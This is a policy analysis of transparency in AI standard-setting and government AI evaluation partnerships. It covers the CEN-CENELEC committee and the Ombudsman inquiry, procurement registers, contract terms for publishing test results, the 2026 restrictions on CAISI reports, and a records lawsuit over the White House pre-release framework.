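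CEN and CENELEC keep minutes, but under their rules working documents should not leave the participating organisations. The public can read the committee's website and its newsletter on inclusiveness, which has about 500 subscribers. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body, but by then the experts have made most of the choices.

In January 2025 the European Commission said that the minutes go onto the committee's internal platform after each meeting. In August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department did not receive the minutes directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials in one of the department's units can log in to the committee's folders. These statements can all be true, since being able to read a document on someone else's system may not count as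 holding it, but the distinction doesn't help a member of the public who wants to know what happened at a meeting.

In February 2024 the committee held a full meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Irish standards body had organised it, and a university hosted the next one in Bath. The venue probably didn't change anyone's vote, but people who can't read the minutes have little besides such details to judge the committee by, so the secrecy makes them more suspicious.

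### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the process. She found that hard to reconcile with a court ruling that requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

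The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did accept this duty. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission will also review the finished standards, and EU governments and the European Parliament can object to them.

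It defended keeping drafts and minutes secret by arguing that they are not yet law, so the court's ruling that the public must have access to finished standards does not apply to them. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not address most of what the campaigners asked for. A committee can publish the name of each expert's employer without excluding anyone. If personal data is the obstacle, it can list only the organisations, as NIST did.

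In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee but that important issues remained. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public might also have a right to the minutes and the list of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

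The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and the standards would get a meaningful review before approval. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

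The Commission doesn't have to follow these suggestions, but it could do so through its existing request to CEN and CENELEC, which already requires a report every six months that covers how well different interests are represented. The Commission could ask them to publish that part of the report, with the number of experts from each kind of organisation and the share who answered the questionnaire. Future requests could require publication from the start.

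### Comparing the three

| | NIST's consortium | EU code of practice | CEN and CENELEC's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open invitation; NIST accepts members | Commission appoints the chairs and hires contractors; wide participation in comments | National standards bodies appoint experts |
| Who settles the text | NIST | The chairs, subject to the Commission's assessment | National bodies vote; the Commission decides whether to give the standard legal effect |
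| Declarations | No general declaration of funders, it seems | Chairs must be independent; contractors must have no harmful conflicting interests | Experts' employers and clients not shown, even to other members |
| Names the public can see | Member organisations | Chairs and contractors | No membership list |
| Minutes and drafts | No regular minutes, it seems; draft guidance open for comment | Successive drafts, but no full record of the discussions | Minutes for participants only; drafts at the public comment stage |

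Of the three, the European committee discloses the least, although its standards will have the strongest legal effect. This is partly because CEN and CENELEC developed their procedures for subjects such as machinery, where fewer people outside the industry wanted to know who had argued for what. They also sell their documents, so openness costs them income, while NIST gives its guidance away.

Standards bodies can work much more openly. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, puts its drafts, minutes and most of its discussions online for free, and engineers from competing companies still take part. They may negotiate some compromises privately beforehand, as people on the AI committee might if it published its minutes, but outsiders can at least follow each change to the text.

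The code's use of independent chairs is appealing for decisions about rights and acceptable risk. It works less well for hundreds of pages of technical detail, which thirteen people could not write alone. It also shifts the problem of conflicts of interest to the support staff, whom officials may be less likely to check.

### Industry's case for taking part

The Commission told the Ombudsman that industry's role is central because turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and because companies will be the standards' main users.

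This is persuasive as far as workability goes. Suppose a committee wants developers to keep a record of every decision an AI system makes. An engineer who has run such a system will know how much storage this needs, which records would help someone investigate a failure, and which would expose users' private data. Without such an engineer, the committee might write a requirement that companies cannot meet or, more likely, one they can meet without making anyone safer. Companies that helped write a standard may also be more willing to follow it.

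But an engineer's knowledge of what a safeguard costs does not settle how much protection people should have. The Commission faced this problem when it considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. It found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to itself well and still harm the public. Campaigners have said that industry has even more influence in international committees than in European ones, though the standard may focus on organisations simply because it is meant to help them manage themselves.

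Committees could give developers' engineers a large part in deciding how to measure an error rate. But when they decide what rate is acceptable, they should record the main options and which kinds of organisation supported each. Officials reviewing the draft can then see whether a choice had support beyond the companies it benefits.

Each expert should also state publicly who pays for their time on the committee. The answer is obvious and harmless for an engineer at Google, but other members would learn much more from the answer of a consultant, or of a nonprofit that uses a developer's grant to fund its seat.

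## What the government must publish about its partners

CEN and CENELEC can keep their minutes from the public because they are private bodies. A government that pays a partner usually has to publish the partner's name and the amount it paid. But an unpaid partner can work with an agency for years without appearing in any spending record.

### The public registers

| Register | What an entry contains | When it must appear | What it usually leaves out |
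|---|---|---|---|
| USAspending.gov (US) | Recipient, amount, dates, awarding office and a short description; for contracts, also the number of offers | Within 30 days of the award, though Defense Department contract data appears 90 days late | Lower-level subcontractors, conflict plans, results |
| Tenders Electronic Daily (EU) | Winner, value, number of bids | The EU body must send the award notice within 30 days of signing | Most subcontractors, bidders' declarations, results |
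| Find a Tender (UK) | Supplier, price, dates, type of procedure, reasons for a direct award | Before signing, with final details within 30 days afterwards | Most subcontractors, the content of the conflicts assessment, results |

NIST announced its unpaid partnership with OpenMined on its news page, but no general rule required it to.

The US government publishes its spending on USAspending, and its calls for bids and justifications for direct contracts on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site. USAspending counts the money an agency has committed, which can be far less than a contract's ceiling. For example, Signature Science's agreement with CAISI allows orders of up to $3 million, but only the orders CAISI places would count as spending. Main contractors must also report their direct subcontractors above a few tens of thousands of dollars, but the record doesn't include those subcontractors'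 own subcontractors.

The European Commission's award notice for its 2025 AI safety tender should name the winners of all six lots, including those that have not announced their contracts. It might not name the subcontractors, in which case readers might know that GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are working on Lot 1 only because SecureBio and FAR.AI chose to mention them.

The British register is the most useful before a contract begins, because a department must give notice of a direct award while rivals can still object. For contracts above £5 million, the department must also publish the contract and report on the supplier's performance, but few AI research contracts are that large.

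Freedom of information laws let outsiders request documents the government hasn't published, such as the contract, the conflicts assessment or a report. Agencies can refuse on grounds such as security and commercial secrecy. The laws cover only records the government holds, so if officials never asked an evaluator who funds it, the public can't find out this way.

### Tracing two awards

Find a Tender gives each purchase an identifier that links its notices, so readers can trace the Mila contract through them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's first notice, on 23 April 2025, planned for work to run from 15 May 2025 to 31 March 2026. But the award notice did not appear until 19 May, and the pause of eight working days before signing lasted almost to the end of the month. Mila either started about two weeks late or began without a signed contract. The final details notice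 should give the actual dates.

The April notice explains fairly well who controls the findings. Yoshua Bengio, as chair, decides the report's scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and reviews the text. The notice is less clear about the money, because it does not split the £720,000 between the writers' pay and Mila's own costs. It also has "No" beside the entry for voluntary, community and social enterprises, although Mila is a nonprofit, so someone searching the register for contracts with nonprofits could easily miss this one.

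The public knows less about SecureBio's work for the American centre, CAISI, than about its work for the EU. When SecureBio announced the EU work in February 2026, it mentioned "an earlier award" from CAISI but gave no amount, date or legal form, and NIST does not seem to have a news item about the award. SecureBio described its EU work much more fully, including studies that compare models with human experts.

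A journalist could search USAspending for awards from NIST to SecureBio, and then search the subcontracts. An entry would show the price and the type of award. It would probably not show which models SecureBio tested, or whether officials knew it also worked for Anthropic. Finding no entry would not prove there was no award, since SecureBio could have worked under another contractor or received too little money to appear.

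### Who controls the findings

A government contract can give the agency, the partner or both the right to publish. Under the usual US terms for research contracts, the government can use and release the resulting data, and researchers can publish scientific articles based on it. An agency can choose stricter terms that require its permission to publish. Defence contractors generally need approval to release even unclassified information, except for fundamental research. The European Commission's standard contracts give the EU ownership of the results. Researchers funded by grants usually have the most freedom to publish.

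The developer also has some control over what is published, because it supplies the model. An evaluator may have signed an access agreement that lets the developer redact the evaluator's report, and a government contract does not cancel that agreement. Federal staff also face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets. An official who wants to publish the results therefore has to agree on terms with both the developer and the evaluator before testing starts.

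Executive Order 14409 gives the government even more control over classified tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a June 2026 letter from Senator Budd's office. A developer could therefore hand over its model and not learn what the government found.

### Contract terms for publishing safely

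An agency can protect a partner's right to publish and still hold back details that would help an attacker. The contract could include these terms, which the developer should sign too:

1. The partner may publish its methods, results and conclusions, including unfavourable ones.
2. The agency and the developer see the draft at the same time and have 30 days to object. If they do not reply, the partner can publish.
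3. They can object only to classified information, trade secrets, secret test questions, personal data, or details that would help someone cause serious harm.
4. Whoever objects must mark the exact words and give the reason. The partner may replace them with a summary, and the published version shows where it did so.
5. A reviewer with the necessary clearance, whom all three accepted before the work began, settles disputes within 14 days.
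6. If the report describes a flaw that the developer can fix, the reviewer may delay that part for up to 90 days.
7. The partner can always warn the agency about a serious danger, whatever its agreement with the developer.

Under these terms, an unclassified finding could be delayed by at most 134 days (30 + 14 + 90), or about four and a half months. Most of the report could come out after six weeks.

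Suppose an uplift study finds that beginners complete six of ten laboratory steps with a model's help and four without it. The evaluator could safely publish those numbers, the model's name and the number of participants. It should withhold which two extra steps the model helped them complete and what they asked it. Readers could still judge whether the risk was serious and whether the study was large enough to support the conclusion.

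American and British testing depends on the developer's consent, so a developer may refuse to sign. If the agency still wants to test the model in private, it should at least publish that the developer would not allow a public report.

### The June 2026 restrictions

A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who reportedly included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing its findings inside government.

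Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June. He supported the effort to secure American systems and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage AI technology. But he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, which had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

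Reports on Chinese models soon resumed. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released the results nine days later (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). On 23 July it published a joint study with the British institute (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A report on Z.ai's next model followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026).

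In October the centre also issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance recommending that developers notify the government of incidents and share information about them publicly. It published the draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November.

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November was too sweeping in saying that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's news list specifically lacks assessments of American models since June, but it does not seem to include any from the preceding year either. The last appears to be a joint test with the British institute, from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The June instruction may therefore have prevented reports that CAISI was planning, but it did not end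 a regular series on American models.

There are two plausible reasons for publishing reports only on Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so a public report tells attackers little they could not learn themselves, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might help them. The administration also gains more politically from publicising weaknesses in a rival country's models than from embarrassing American companies. Publishing an assessment of an American model some months after its release would help show which reason matters more.

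CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a government can safely publish. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its kind. These findings are useful to a company deciding whether to install the model, and they don't explain how to carry out an attack.

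### The records lawsuit

The White House has been more secretive about its framework for testing frontier models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August 2026 and sued four federal bodies on 1 September, including Cairncross's office and the Commerce Department. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The following week, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

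The government released 132 pages in mid-September, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also agreed that month on which records the government would look for. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

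A small news site summarised the refusal letter and the attached list of documents in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI developers, totalling 46 pages, which name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

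Outsiders can learn something even from this list about how officials choose trusted partners. The government said it withheld the names because they came from developers' confidential customer lists. Organisations that were not already customers may therefore have had little chance of selection, and published criteria could prevent existing customers from having this kind of advantage. The messages began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials seem to have cleared the first partners before they finished writing the rules, although they may have used an earlier draft.

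The risk of a leak justifies keeping the partners' names secret, but the government had weaker grounds for withholding the whole framework. It cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal advice. US courts generally protect an agency's discussions before a decision more strongly than the policy it adopts. But if officials properly classified the text, the security exemption alone could justify withholding it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

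The refusal covers only the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, not NIST. Someone who wants CAISI's agreements with outside evaluators would probably have to send NIST a separate request.

### The centre's links to the White House

The Associated Press relied on two former officials for its November story on the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. They withheld their names because they feared repercussions for current staff. Some critics worry the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

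The change seems to have started months earlier. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, around April to help manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials were now to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

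If these reports are right, Cairncross helped to stop the centre's publications in June, and his office refused to release the framework in October. He would now also supervise some of the people who test the models. This does not show that anyone has changed a finding, and the Associated Press story gives no example. But a partner that works with the centre needs to know who can stop its report, and an informal arrangement leaves that unclear. The centre could fix this by publishing a rule on who approves reports, the grounds for refusal, and how long the decision may take.

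The move could also make records harder to get. Both White House offices respond to freedom of information requests, but the government can more easily withhold papers that pass through the president's advisers. It has already used that argument to justify part of its refusal in the Protect Democracy case.

### What secrecy protects

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the US government shares with the public. The comparison works well for overall results but less well for methods. A detailed report on an AI model could teach an attacker which safeguards fail and how, a risk that crash test reports don't carry. Developers could also train their models on published test questions. If every unfavourable result became public immediately, some developers might stop volunteering their models for testing.

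These are good reasons to protect test questions, working attacks, unfixed flaws and sometimes a partner's identity, but they do not apply to most of what an outsider needs to judge how the government chose a partner. An agency can nearly always publish the legal form, the price, the selection criteria, the partner's main ties to developers and what officials did about those ties. Where publishing even the partner's name would be dangerous, the agency can publish totals, such as how many trusted partners are banks, hospitals or utilities, and let an auditor with security clearance or a congressional committee see the full list.

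Test results are often safe to publish after a delay. Once a developer has released a model and fixed a flaw, the government could state whether the model passed and describe the flaw in general terms. A fixed review date would help, because officials otherwise have little reason to reconsider whether old results should stay secret.

### A checklist for auditors and journalists

The checklist below works for paid and unpaid partners, though an outsider will usually need a records request to get answers about the unpaid ones. Failing to publish an award notice may break the law, while failing to ask about donors is more often just bad practice. The first and seventh questions deserve the most attention, because officials cannot convincingly write down their needs, or consider a partner's conflicts of interest, after they have chosen one. The last column applies the checklist to the Mila contract.

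| Question | Where to look | Mila, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did officials describe the work in writing before they chose a partner? | Dated agency file | Unclear |
| 2. Did they name the legal form and the grounds for using it? | Register or announcement | Yes |
| 3. Did other organisations hear about the work in time to compete or object? | Call for bids or advance notice | Yes |
| 4. If there was no competition, did officials look for alternatives? | Published justification | The notices do not mention a search |
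| 5. If there was one, did officials fix the criteria and weights before the bids arrived? | Call for bids | Does not apply |
| 6. Did the partner and its subcontractors declare their funders, ties to developers and access to models? | Declarations, checked against funders' databases | Unclear |
| 7. Did someone without ties to the partner assess each conflict before the award and choose a remedy? | Conflicts assessment | An assessment exists, but its contents are not public |
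| 8. Did the agency publish the main ties and remedies? | Notice or agency website | No |
| 9. Can the public find out who did the work? | Subcontract data; credits in the final report | Yes, the report names its writers |
| 10. Do the terms limit who can delay or change the findings, and why? | Contract and any agreement with a developer | The chair controls the scope; other limits are unclear |
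| 11. Did the findings appear on time, with any redactions marked? | Agency's and partner's websites | The report came out in February 2026 |
| 12. Did the agency explain later changes to the price or the work? | Change notices and spending records | Unclear |
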